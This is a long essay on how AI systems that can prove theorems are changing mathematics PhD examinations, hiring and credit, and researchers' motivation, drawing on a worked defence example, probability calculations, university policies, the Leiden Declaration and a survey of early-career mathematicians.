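Koberda thinks that a thesis should ordinarily still contain new mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch would accept one without the first proof of any result, as long as it was original in its ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis. That would protect a student whose problem a model solves in the fourth year. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October also wanted to protect such students, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends valuing the expertise gained from independent proofs and partial progress, even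 when AI-generated work overlaps with them. Etingof and Gerovitch's standard would be harder to apply, because examiners roughly agree on what counts as a new theorem but have much less practice judging whether a synthesis is good enough for a PhD.

### An example of a defence

Suppose that Clara, the student with the lemma about remainders, has finished her thesis. Her main theorem is that in any list of n whole numbers, some run of neighbouring numbers has a sum divisible by n. A run can be a single number or the whole list. (This is really an old exercise, but it can stand in for a new result.)

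Take n = 5 and the list 3, 4, 1, 6, 2. The neighbours 4 and 1 add up to 5. To prove that such a run always exists, Clara writes down the running totals, starting from 0:

0, 3, 7, 8, 14, 16.

The six running totals leave remainders 0, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1 when divided by 5. Only five remainders are possible, so two totals must share one. Here the totals 3 and 8 both leave remainder 3, so the numbers added between them sum to a multiple of 5, in this case 8 − 3 = 5. The same argument works for every n, because a list of n numbers gives n + 1 totals but only n possible remainders.

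Clara could memorize this proof in a few minutes without having found it herself. The questions below are the kinds that Koberda and Glickenstein recommend.

| Question | A good answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main idea, without the details? | Two running totals must share a remainder, and subtracting them gives the run. | Whether she sees the idea behind the steps |
| Why does the list need n numbers? | With n − 1 numbers there are only n totals, which could all leave different remainders. A list of n − 1 ones has no suitable run. | Whether she knows what the hypothesis is for |
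| Can you always find a run that leaves remainder 1? | No. If every number is a multiple of n, every run leaves remainder 0. | Whether she can tell what breaks when the theorem changes |
| Someone claims that you never need a run longer than half the list. Is that right? | No. In a list of n ones, only the whole list works. | Whether she tests a plausible claim before accepting it |
| Which approach failed? | She tried to build up from n − 1 numbers to n, but a sum divisible by n − 1 need not be divisible by n. | Whether she can explain an obstacle, though she could have rehearsed this |
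| What did AI do, and how did you check it? | A model wrote a program to count the lists of n − 1 remainders with no suitable run. She confirmed by hand that for n = 3 there are two: 1, 1 and 2, 2. | Whether she takes responsibility for a machine's output |
| For n = 4 the program found six such lists. Why six? | The four totals must all leave different remainders. The first is 0, and the others can leave 1, 2 and 3 in any order, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. | Whether she can use the proof on a question that it does not answer |

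A model could help Clara rehearse the earlier questions the night before. She would find it harder to prepare for the question about the six lists, because the examiners could ask many like it and she would have to guess which. Examiners learn most from questions they make up after reading the thesis.

Clara could pass even if a model had found the theorem and the proof, as long as she had since mastered them. This fits Koberda's view that a person can rely heavily on AI and still have intellectual agency, his term for the skill and judgment to take part in mathematics. But the defence would not show whether she can find a proof herself. To learn that, her department would have to give her an unfamiliar problem and time to work on it without AI.

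### Who does badly in oral examinations

Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and discomfort under pressure can all affect a candidate's performance in an oral examination, and he cites Sathi's concern that live examinations reward charisma and speed over depth. Clara might need ten minutes of silent thought before she could explain the six lists. A nervous student might fail to answer at all, then solve the problem after the examination.

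Koberda therefore treats the defence as one piece of evidence among several, and would offer other supervised or extended formats where appropriate. For instance, examiners could give Clara the question on paper, leave her in a room with it for an hour and then ask her to explain her answer. The geometers on Proofs and Prompts add that students must know in advance what examiners expect. These changes would remove much of the advantage of being quick, but would be less help to students who find any conversation with examiners difficult.

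These changes would also take staff time. The geometers want examiners to check that the student has full command of every new result in the thesis, which could take a day for a thesis of three long papers. If three examiners each spent one extra day per student, a department with 15 graduates a year would need 45 working days. That is a lot for a small department, but little compared with the years spent supervising each thesis. The Harvard group acknowledged that many of its recommendations might temporarily increase faculty workload.

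### What departments have done

In September 2026, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff surveyed MIT's mathematics graduate students about AI and discussed the results in an open letter to their department. The department does not seem to have replied publicly. In the wider survey that followed, one respondent wrote that it would be great "if institutes gave guidance instead of platitudes". Another complained that individuals were voicing opinions while nobody spoke officially for departments, journals or funding agencies.

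An MIT-wide committee of students, faculty and staff had already spent five months on a report about this, which it completed in August (MIT (2026)). The report includes four sample policies that instructors can adapt for their courses, under which AI is unrestricted, limited to support, required or prohibited. Sally Kornbluth, MIT's president, called the arrival of generative AI a watershed for all of higher education when she released the report (Kornbluth (2026), in *AI and education*).

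MIT mathematicians Larry Guth and Gigliola Staffilani were also among 24 people who met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to discuss doctoral training. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the group's non-binding recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department.

Glickenstein collected existing rules from several universities, and McGill University's *Use of Generative AI for research* (2026) adds another:

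| University | Work covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame, mathematics | Comprehensive examinations and theses | No AI-generated content without approval and disclosure |
| Oxford, mathematics | Master's dissertations | Students may use AI for literature searches, grammar and help with code, but not for substantial writing or for interpreting mathematics |
| Northwestern, mathematics | Graduate homework | Students may use AI to aid understanding, but must write and check their own answers |
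| Georgia, graduate school | Theses and dissertations | No AI unless the student's committee authorizes it |
| Arizona State, graduate college | Final projects, including theses | The student's committee decides how much AI to permit |
| McGill | Master's and doctoral theses | The university recommends a statement about AI use |

The Georgia rule dates from 2024, when no model could have supplied the main theorem of a mathematics thesis. All of these rules predate OpenAI's October release.

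By late September, 18 of the 50 undergraduate subjects at Harvard College had department-wide limits on AI in final-year theses, and six of those 18 banned it at every stage. Another 17 left the decision to students and their advisers, and 14 were still working on a policy (Connolly and Rose, *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses*, 2026). Tang and Zhao interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians and found them divided over how far AI should go in research and teaching (*Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, 2026).

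News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026) sets out one of the stricter policies, which a department outside mathematics recently approved. Students may not use AI to write any part of a thesis, or even to format the references. They may accept or reject its suggestions for single sentences, but must declare this. Members disagreed about using chatbots for research and brainstorming, so the guidance on those uses is more cautious, and the department will revisit the policy next year.

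Rules of this kind mostly cover the prose, but in a mathematics thesis it matters more who found the argument. A student could follow every rule about writing and still take the whole proof from a model. Glickenstein considers help with grammar and references low-risk if students disclose and check it, and AI-generated proofs high-risk. He notes in his paper that a model drafted some of the prose. Under the stricter policy, students could not use a model this way in a thesis, even if they declared it.

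## Credit and hiring when a theorem no longer shows who can do mathematics

A hiring committee has the same problem as the examiners of a PhD thesis, but less time to deal with it, because it may have hundreds of applicants it has never met. Committees have usually decided whom to interview by looking at applicants' papers. One young mathematician who answered the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues asked how future committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

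### How theorems turn into credit

Mathematicians credit a theorem to whoever proves it first. To establish the date, the author usually posts the proof on arXiv, a free website where researchers put papers before a journal has reviewed them. Once a journal publishes the paper, the author adds it to the publication list that committees read when they award jobs, grants and promotions. Someone who finds the same proof a month later gets little credit, and so does someone who explains the theorem better, however many people learn it from the explanation.

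Bessis calls this system the theorem economy. In his half-joking version of its rules, mathematicians earn no points for definitions, lose points for explanations, and get the best jobs by proving the hardest theorems.

He gives two examples from his own career. He considers a set of new definitions his most original work, but the paper containing them needed hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries, and he never submitted it to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture in his field, and that proof permanently raised his standing. Later, after he had left academia, he announced another theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He now thinks this was foolish, because claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

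Bessis also thinks that the system served mathematics well. It made hiring less arbitrary and less prone to nepotism, because a committee can't easily dismiss a correct proof of a famous conjecture. It even rewarded good definitions indirectly, since settling a big conjecture usually required new concepts. Tao makes a similar point about the goals of mathematics in general. Someone who solved a hard problem often developed a new technique, which other people learned and which eventually reached the textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore reward the solution and expect these other benefits as well, but a solution supplied by a model may not bring them.

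A mathematics professor questioned Bessis's picture in a comment on his essay, writing that colleagues, including some very good ones, care more about what a person brings to their particular community. The professor suspected that the pressure to prove theorems is strongest among people trying to settle famous conjectures.

### How much a committee can learn from a paper

A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI weakens a paper as evidence. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for research posts and 200 of them are strong, meaning that they could do good research from their own understanding. Before AI, 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 5 per cent of the others produce an impressive paper. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an applicant with such a paper is strong is

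(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%.

Now suppose that everyone has AI, and that 90 per cent of the strong applicants and 60 per cent of the others produce an impressive paper. The chance that an applicant with such a paper is strong falls to 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27 per cent. An applicant picked at random would be strong 20 per cent of the time, so the committee now learns very little from the paper.

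An oral test would help. If 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of the others pass it, the chance that an applicant with a paper and a pass is strong rises back to 60 per cent.

| What the applicant has | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive paper, before AI | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Impressive paper, with AI | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Impressive paper, with AI, and a pass in the oral test | 144 | 96 | 60% |
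| A pass in the oral test, whatever the papers | 160 | 160 | 50% |

A paper is good evidence of ability if strong applicants are much more likely than weak ones to have it. Before AI, a strong applicant had the paper with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.05, a ratio of 12. With AI, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. The oral test has a ratio of 4, so it is now much better evidence than the paper.

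Applicants still need an impressive paper. Before AI, 80 of the 840 applicants without one were strong, or about one in ten. With AI, 20 of 340 are strong, or one in 17. A strong applicant who does research without AI risks ending up in this group, and a committee that looks only at papers would have even less reason to interview anyone in it.

The oral test would also take a committee 660 hours, at an hour for each applicant with an impressive paper, compared with 160 hours before AI. The calculation assumes that the test is independent of the paper, but it would not be if applicants only gave a rehearsed talk on a proof that a model had explained to them. If 70 per cent of strong applicants and 40 per cent of the others passed such a test, strong applicants would make up only 40 per cent of those who passed.

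### What applicants have reason to do

The simplest way for applicants to respond is to write more papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363, so monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. These counts include papers in physics, computer science and other subjects as well as mathematics.

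In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic doubts that a committee can ignore the total number of papers and count only the good ones, partly because good papers get harder to notice as the number of ordinary ones grows.

Researchers also have more reason to fear that someone else will finish their work first. Bessis describes how this happened to volunteers who had spent years using Lean to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which she won a Fields Medal in 2022. Early in 2026 the start-up Math Inc built on the volunteers' ideas, stopped communicating with them, and then announced a complete formal proof of about 200,000 lines.

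The volunteers wanted general code that other people could build on, which Math Inc's proof did not provide. Somebody still has to write that code, but they can no longer get credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, advised young people to work on less glamorous projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

Those volunteers had worked in the open, and others may be more careful about sharing their ideas. Describing an unproved idea in a seminar used to be fairly safe, because a listener would probably need months to prove it. Now a listener might give it to a model the same evening. Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive. If that happens, students will lose the most, because they learn a great deal from hearing about unfinished work.

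Anyone who competes for jobs is also under pressure to pay for the best models, or to find a department that will. Tasmin Chu points out that this penalizes mathematicians with ethical objections to AI companies. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Chu also expects AI to worsen the pressure to publish, and fears that many early-career mathematicians will leave within five years unless the profession agrees on reasonable norms.

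### Judging people in person

Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics to give up its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on priority and publication records. They propose that departments judge candidates more by sustained mathematical interaction, through talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work. Committees would still consider papers but would not treat them as decisive.

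*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) proposes that committees look for mathematicians who have contributed to people's understanding of mathematics, through original papers or in other ways, and who are excellent at communicating it. Candidates could get credit for explaining mathematics that AI produced if they played a critical part in translating it for other people. The theorem economy gave hardly any credit for such work.

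In September, a group of theoretical computer scientists proposed more specifically that committees review at most three works per applicant and hold "chalk talks", in which candidates explain their research at a board and answer technical questions. The limit would remove much of the reason to write many papers, but committees would still need the talks to judge whether applicants understand the works they submit.

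*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models how applicants might respond to different hiring rules. In the model, applicants either study their field deeply, which takes more effort, or use AI to produce papers without understanding them. Departments see only how many papers an applicant has and whether they passed a test. Applicants who understand their field always pass, and some fraction of the others fail.

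Suppose a job is worth 1 to an applicant, the extra effort of deep study reduces that by 0.4, and departments hire whoever passes a test of understanding. An applicant who studies deeply gets the job and ends up with 0.6. If 90 per cent of those who don't understand fail the test, an applicant who relies on AI has a 10 per cent chance of the job, worth 0.1, so deep study is the better choice. If only 30 per cent fail, relying on AI is worth 0.7 and becomes the better choice.

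Pal and Park's example has 100 applicants, of whom 30 have high potential, 50 medium and 20 low. Those with high potential produce many papers whether or not they aim for understanding. Those with medium potential have to choose between understanding and a long list of papers, and those with low potential have neither. The test catches 90 per cent of the applicants who don't understand.

If departments require both many papers and a pass, the 30 high-potential applicants study deeply and the 50 medium ones use AI. Five of the 50 pass by luck, so 30 of the 35 people hired (86 per cent) understand their field. If departments hire anyone who passes, the medium applicants no longer need many papers, so they study deeply too. Then 80 of the 82 people hired (98 per cent) understand their field.

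In the earlier calculation, ignoring papers lowered the share of strong applicants from 60 to 50 per cent, but it left out the applicants' choices. A department that stops requiring a long list of papers gives people time to learn. Pal and Park find that dropping the requirement works better only if low-potential applicants are fairly rare, because a few of them will always pass by luck.

Pal and Park also describe how the system can get stuck. If committees hire on papers alone, nobody studies deeply, however good the test is. If committees believe that nobody studies deeply, they will treat every pass on the test as luck, so deep study isn't worth the effort. A single department can't change this, so Pal and Park conclude that departments need to commit together, in advance, to rewarding understanding.

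The model is too simple to predict what will happen. In the model, people learn nothing from using AI, though many real researchers clearly do. Departments can also leave every post empty, while most real departments need people to teach courses. But the advice to publish the hiring rules early seems sound, because students have to decide how to spend their PhDs years before any committee reads the results.

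Tao's rule that journal authors must be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result could save committees some of this work. If journals enforced it, a published paper would again be some evidence that its author understood the mathematics. Journals would have to decide who judges the talk and whether every co-author must be able to give it. The judges would also have to ask unexpected questions, since a model can help an author prepare a fluent lecture.

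### Who gains when committees judge taste

A committee that relies less on theorems has to rely more on its own opinion of the candidate. Koberda warns that judging people by their "taste" can entrench patronage. Committee members may see good taste in candidates who like the same problems they do, and who learned to talk about those problems from the same few supervisors.

This could happen even if the oral test were as accurate overall as before. Suppose half of the 660 applicants with impressive papers come from departments the committee knows well. Among strong applicants, 90 per cent of these insiders and 70 per cent of the outsiders pass. Among weaker applicants, 30 per cent of insiders and 10 per cent of outsiders pass.

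| | Strong applicants who pass | Others who pass | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 81 | 72 | 53% |
| Outsiders | 63 | 24 | 72% |
| Everyone | 144 | 96 | 60% |

The totals are the same as before, so the committee would see nothing wrong. But nearly two-thirds of those who pass are insiders, and a strong outsider is three times as likely to fail as a strong insider. The outsiders who pass are better on average.

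Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal is especially open to this problem, because candidates who already know people in the department have more chances for sustained interaction. A short chalk talk with the same kinds of questions for everyone would be fairer, though it favours people who think quickly in public. Committees could also include an examiner from outside the candidate's circle, write down their criteria beforehand, and check afterwards who passed. None of these steps would protect an unknown candidate as well as proving a hard theorem did when only people could prove one.

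### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed statement so far on how mathematicians should give credit for work done with AI. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University with about 60 participants from ten countries. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight months writing it and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and as of June 2,616 people had signed it, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze (The Next Web, *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*).

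The working group warns that committees may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, and work on the kinds of problems that AI can solve. That would harm people who can't get the tools or who refuse to use them because they reject the values of the companies that control them. The group thinks students and early-career mathematicians often have the most to lose.

It asks mathematicians to do the following:

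- Include a section in each paper that discloses the AI models, proof checkers and other software they used.
- Take full responsibility for the proofs and the references, whatever tool produced them.
- Give credit only to people, and never list an AI system as an author.
- Search for the earlier work behind an AI result, and say so in the paper if they can't trace it.

The group also wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, because press releases and blog posts can't replace review.

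The last request in the list may matter most for credit. A model can combine ideas from several papers without naming any of them, and their authors then lose citations that help them get jobs. Someone who uses the model's output in a paper can restore some of that credit by finding the sources and citing them.

Disclosure is less useful to a hiring committee, because it depends on honesty. Applicants will have a reason to hide their AI use if committees give them less credit when they disclose it, but a committee that ignores disclosures has to judge by the paper. Committees could avoid both problems by using disclosures to decide what to ask in the interview.

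### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, days after the Navier–Stokes result was announced, 25 Fields medallists published the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They had won their medals between 1978 and 2026, and included Pierre Deligne, Simon Donaldson, Maryna Viazovska, James Maynard, Scholze and Tao, who posted the letter on his blog. A week later, more than 7,000 other people had signed it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

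The medallists argue that AI companies want to solve famous problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians use them to reach new understanding. In their view, producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to the earlier work they used, which raises questions of plagiarism. They also accept that AI could improve and speed up real mathematical study, and that their profession will have to adapt.

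The medallists' letter does not explain how it should adapt and contains no proposals on credit or hiring. If solving a problem is only a stand-in for understanding, as they write, then departments should stop giving jobs mainly to people who solve problems. The medallists could have drawn this conclusion at little risk to themselves, unlike a postdoc with two good explanations and no new theorem. Bessis jokes that mathematicians are free to say whatever they want once they have a Fields Medal.

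Some mathematicians disagreed with the letter. Tim Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, explained on his blog why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted on Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. He expects that many people may have to work together to interpret an AI system's output, as they already do with the longest human proofs. Those people would need jobs and credit too, so his view also implies a move away from the theorem economy.

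### What has changed so far

Most of the new rules come from arXiv, the preprint server where most mathematicians first post their papers. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they clearly haven't checked. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. An author who checks the references but understands nothing else in the paper can still avoid the ban.

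Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science people can put on record.

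A limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, far more than most mathematicians ever wrote before AI. The limit will help the moderators but will hardly change what an ambitious applicant does.

Journals and conferences have moved more slowly. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, which publishes many journals, issued a second version of its editorial policy on AI in May. In theoretical computer science, where conferences matter as much as journals, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes sorting submissions into separate tracks. Feige writes that work done almost entirely by AI is increasingly often as good as the papers at major conferences. The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far withheld its prize for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November, but under rules it already had.

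No mathematics department seems to have announced new hiring criteria. In their Harvard CMSA report, the 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommend that universities adjust what they reward as the relative value of different kinds of work changes, and that mathematicians get credit for contributing to large collaborations. They urged departments to act at once on the suggestions they could already carry out. Some mathematicians want stricter rules, and would not hire people who substitute AI output for their own work.

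Hiring committees are now choosing among applicants who did most of their research before models could do it for them, so this year's papers are still better evidence of mathematical ability than next year's will be. One speaker in *The Dialectical Theorem* suggests finding out what departments really value by waiting to see whom they hire.

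## Motivation to do research when a machine may finish first

Better hiring rules will do little for mathematics if people no longer want to do research. Someone who starts on an open problem today may work on it for months and then learn that a model solved it overnight. How much they mind depends on why they were working on it. Mathematicians have at least six motives, and AI affects each one differently:

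- **Curiosity:** they want to know what is true and why. A model may tell them sooner.
- **The pleasure of solving:** they enjoy being stuck and getting unstuck. They still can, as long as they don't ask a model for the answer.
- **Being first:** they want to find what nobody has found before. A model that finishes earlier takes this away completely.
- **Being useful:** they want to add something that other people would otherwise lack. They add little by proving a theorem that a model would have proved next week.
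- **Company:** they like working with people who care about the same questions. This depends on how people treat one another once they all have AI.
- **A career:** they want to earn a living from mathematics, which depends on what employers reward.

Until recently one good theorem could satisfy all six. Now mathematicians may have to choose between them.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common some of these motives are. Nature Portfolio (2025) asked 568 PhD students in the US, across all subjects, for their most important reasons for enrolling. Continuing to do research came first (76 per cent), then interest in the subject (61 per cent) and an academic career (45 per cent). *In a new survey AI scores high as a math learning tool* (eSchool News, 2026) describes a survey of younger students, in which 57 per cent said the thrill of problem solving had sparked their interest in mathematics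 and 41 per cent credited an inspiring teacher.

### What early-career mathematicians answered

The best evidence on how AI has changed people's motivation comes from an online survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT. It was open to graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Colleagues at other universities passed it on, often through departmental email lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. About 85 per cent were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

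Brandenberger and colleagues give most of their results as charts. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) report the percentages.

| Question | Most common view | Opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed over the last couple of months? | Lower: 69.9% | Higher: 9% |
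| How have AI developments affected your motivation to do research? | Less motivated: 77% | More motivated: 10% |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | No: 55% | Yes: 31% |
| How will AI affect your chance of a tenure-track job? | Harder to get: 76% | Easier to get: 7% |

About three-quarters would also be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Of the 264 people who answered that question, 86 would be very unhappy and six very happy.

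The 69.9 per cent figure has had the most attention, but it is easy to misread because it counts everyone whose chance of staying has fallen, whether from 90 to 85 per cent or from 90 to 10. Although 81 per cent of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to.

The question about staying also doesn't mention AI, and young scientists in the US have had other reasons to leave. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical science after the government cut research funding in early 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months. Still, AI is probably the main reason for the mathematicians' answers, because their survey was about AI and "the last couple of months" covered the summer in which models began to settle famous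 problems.

Brandenberger and colleagues say plainly that their survey is not rigorous. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and those who were worried may have been keener to answer. Suppose that people whose chance of staying had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If they made up a share x of all early-career mathematicians, their share of the answers would be

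3x / (3x + 1 − x) = 0.699,

which gives x = 0.44. Even with a bias that strong, more than two in five would have become less likely to stay.

Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, and the survey closed six weeks before the Riemann proof, so people may have become gloomier or calmer since. One respondent thought many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better with time. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol has since invited researchers to explain their views in public (Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*), though he doesn't intend a rigorous survey either.

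### Paying for a tool they don't enjoy

Respondents use AI mostly as an assistant. Among those who listed their uses, 85 per cent use it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for errors and 54 per cent to prove particular results, such as a lemma. Only 13 per cent have used it to produce a complete proof.

Most respondents with a subscription pay at least part of the cost themselves. Twenty per cent get help with the cost from an adviser or research group, and 12 per cent have free access from an AI company. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), about 17 per cent of all respondents subscribe to ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month.

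Some mathematicians use AI because they like the results. One said that it had made their research faster and their results stronger. Another gets stuck less often because the model never runs out of suggestions. But they have also missed obvious ideas that the model didn't suggest, because it is hard to keep looking when a model has already offered several ideas.

Others feel they have no choice but to use AI. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use it in mathematics, but fears being left behind by people who do. If the whole field agreed on limits, this person would follow them strictly and perhaps use AI even less than allowed.

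Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) writes that for a long time she had "the ideal job", and that the trouble began before AI, when mathematicians started to treat colleagues as heroes for their technical feats and their many papers in prestigious journals. The comparison explains why mathematicians might pay for AI even if they dislike it, just as an athlete may hate drugs and still take them if rivals do. It fits the competition between mathematicians but not what they produce, because a drug does nothing for the spectators, whereas a theorem proved with AI is as true and as useful as any other.

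### They like understanding, but not digestion

Brandenberger and colleagues also asked people to choose up to five favourite aspects of being in mathematics. DeepTech reports that the two most popular choices were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with problem solving third.

Digestion is the work of turning a checked proof into something the community understands. When Brandenberger and colleagues asked respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if digestion became their main creative task, more than half said they would rather leave, even though people with these preferences might be expected to welcome such work.

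The wording explains some of this, because Brandenberger and colleagues described digestion as giving talks, writing surveys, talking to others and contributing to textbooks. Those activities mainly help other people understand, and someone can love understanding a proof but hate writing a survey about it. One respondent objected to the word "digestion" itself, which they thought AI companies had introduced.

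Respondents also doubted that the job would exist. One complained that the people who talk about it most already have tenure, and couldn't imagine anyone funding it on a large scale.

Many also want to reach the understanding through their own work. One respondent compared a machine's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Anyone can walk across and check that every plank is solid, but they never touch the rock of the valley below or learn why the bridge had to be built there. The respondent added that before AI, someone had usually walked through the valley and could describe it.

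The answers on beauty are harder to interpret because the option combined creating beautiful mathematics with appreciating it, and AI may give people more to appreciate while leaving them less to create. One respondent saw no good reason to quit, arguing that mathematics is either beautiful or it isn't, whoever does it best. That is a good reply to someone who mainly enjoys appreciating mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to create it.

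### Readers and writers in the same library

Two mathematicians have imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain the answer to any question, and they reacted in opposite ways. Daniel Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited". He expects they would ask about the Riemann hypothesis and then about their own favourite problems, and would work until they understood the answers.

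In a post that became one of the most widely read responses to OpenAI's ten results in August, Kirwin Hampshire asks whether authors would keep writing books if such a library existed. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes the post at length. Hampshire describes a "profound spiritual crisis" and days of "screaming internally". Hampshire closely connects the feeling of learning mathematics with discovery and creation, and expects prompting a model for new proofs to be as "auraless as ordering doordash".

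Most mathematicians enjoy, to some degree, both understanding solutions, as Litt describes, and finding them, as Hampshire describes, so both accounts can be right about the same person. For example, a respondent who had used AI to settle a few research questions was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the struggle and felt "depleted".

AI is mostly good news for mathematicians motivated by curiosity. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises beginners to make the most of it "in order to know more mathematics". In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, recalls facing 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would help. A model now points him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. One survey respondent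 was fairly relaxed about the change because advancing the frontier, though exciting, had never been their goal: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

The pleasure of solving problems is more fragile. Avigad writes that the mathematicians he talks to seem less worried about their jobs than about what doing mathematics will feel like. He says they are driven by the moments when they get lost in a problem, perhaps in the shower or in a queue for coffee. AI threatens these moments because it is hard to keep struggling with a question that ChatGPT can answer in seconds.

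Mathematicians can choose not to ask ChatGPT, but this is harder than not looking up the solution to a crossword. A crossword takes an hour and its solver doesn't expect to learn anything from the answer, whereas a mathematician has to resist for months while wanting to know the answer and perhaps needing it for a paper. Giving in once can also make the next attempt harder. One respondent, who sometimes has AI explain each step of a paper, finds that every time they skip the struggle, it gets harder the next time.

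Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and joined OpenAI's safety team, does mathematics largely because he enjoys it and is good at it. "I enjoy the challenge, the process, resolving confusions, finding strategies," Noahpinion quotes him as saying. He thinks many people who do mathematics mainly for the pleasure of solving problems might stop if that pleasure disappeared. Yu Deng, who won the medal on the same day, expects people to supply new theories and ideas while AI fills in technical details. He told reporters that mathematicians will redefine what counts as a detail as AI improves, and that the joy will not change.

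Deng's answer describes how mathematicians coped with earlier machines, but it works only while people can find work at a higher level than AI has reached. One respondent now leaves details to AI and concentrates on the larger picture. They get more done than before but are much more pessimistic, and they expect AI to overtake them at that too within a year.

### The risk of losing a long race

For people who want to be first, the danger grows with the length of the project. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody with a model solves the problem. The chance that it is still open after m months is 0.95 to the power m:

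- 90 per cent after two months
- 54 per cent after a year
- 16 per cent after three years.

If AI cut a one-year project to four months, the chance of finishing first would rise from 54 to 81 per cent. So even people who don't enjoy using AI have a strong reason to use it, and each person who speeds up makes it harder for others to finish first.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, but it is not unreasonably high. On Epoch AI's list of 68 hard Erdős problems, people and AI systems solved a quarter in about two months. At that rate, only 18 per cent would still be open after a year. Most researchers face a smaller risk because few other problems attract so much computing power, but they cannot tell how small it is.

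One respondent has already dropped at least two projects, because they might spend two months on a well-known conjecture only for a model to solve it. Another works only on problems they invented, which aren't in the literature, and still worries that someone will give those problems to a model. Partial results used to offer some protection, since a mathematician who got halfway could publish that half. One respondent thinks this is no longer possible, because someone may publish the full solution too soon afterwards.

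Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but no longer works on them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no point anymore" now that AI can solve them. He is still interested in what AI finds, and was one of the nine mathematicians who rewrote the unit distance proof in a simpler form. He also expects many and perhaps most good mathematicians to use AI.

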